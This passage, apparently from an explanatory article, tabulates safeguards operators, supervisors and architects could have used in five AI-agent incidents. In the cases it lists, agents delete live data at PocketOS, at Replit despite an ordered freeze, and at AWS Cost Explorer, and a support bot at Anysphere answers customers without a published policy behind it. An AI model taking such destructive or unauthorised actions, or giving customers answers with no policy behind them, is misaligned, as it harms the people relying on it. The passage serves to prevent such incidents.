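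The evidence from PocketOS and Replit fits a bad setup much better than a careless operator. Too little is public about the AWS outage to say how much of the fault lay with the engineers. The table lists what each role could have done, as far as the published facts allow.

| Case | Operator | Supervisor | Architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Refuse the deletion, if a prompt appeared | Test the backups beforehand; know whom to call at Railway | Limit the token and keep it out of reach; keep a separate backup; make deletions reversible |
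| Replit, July 2025 | Little, having already ordered a freeze | Check recovery options without relying on the agent | Separate live data from development; enforce the freeze in software |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Refuse the deletion, or keep Kiro's prompts on | Ask to see the plan before work on a live system | Correct the role's permissions; require a second reviewer |
| Amazon's shopping site, early 2026 | Check the agent's advice against a current source | Watch for outdated pages among the agent's sources | Limit how far one engineer's mistake can spread |
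| Anysphere's support bot, April 2025 | None, since the bot answered customers directly | Sample replies; follow up a rise in login questions | Require a published policy behind each answer, or a handover to a person |
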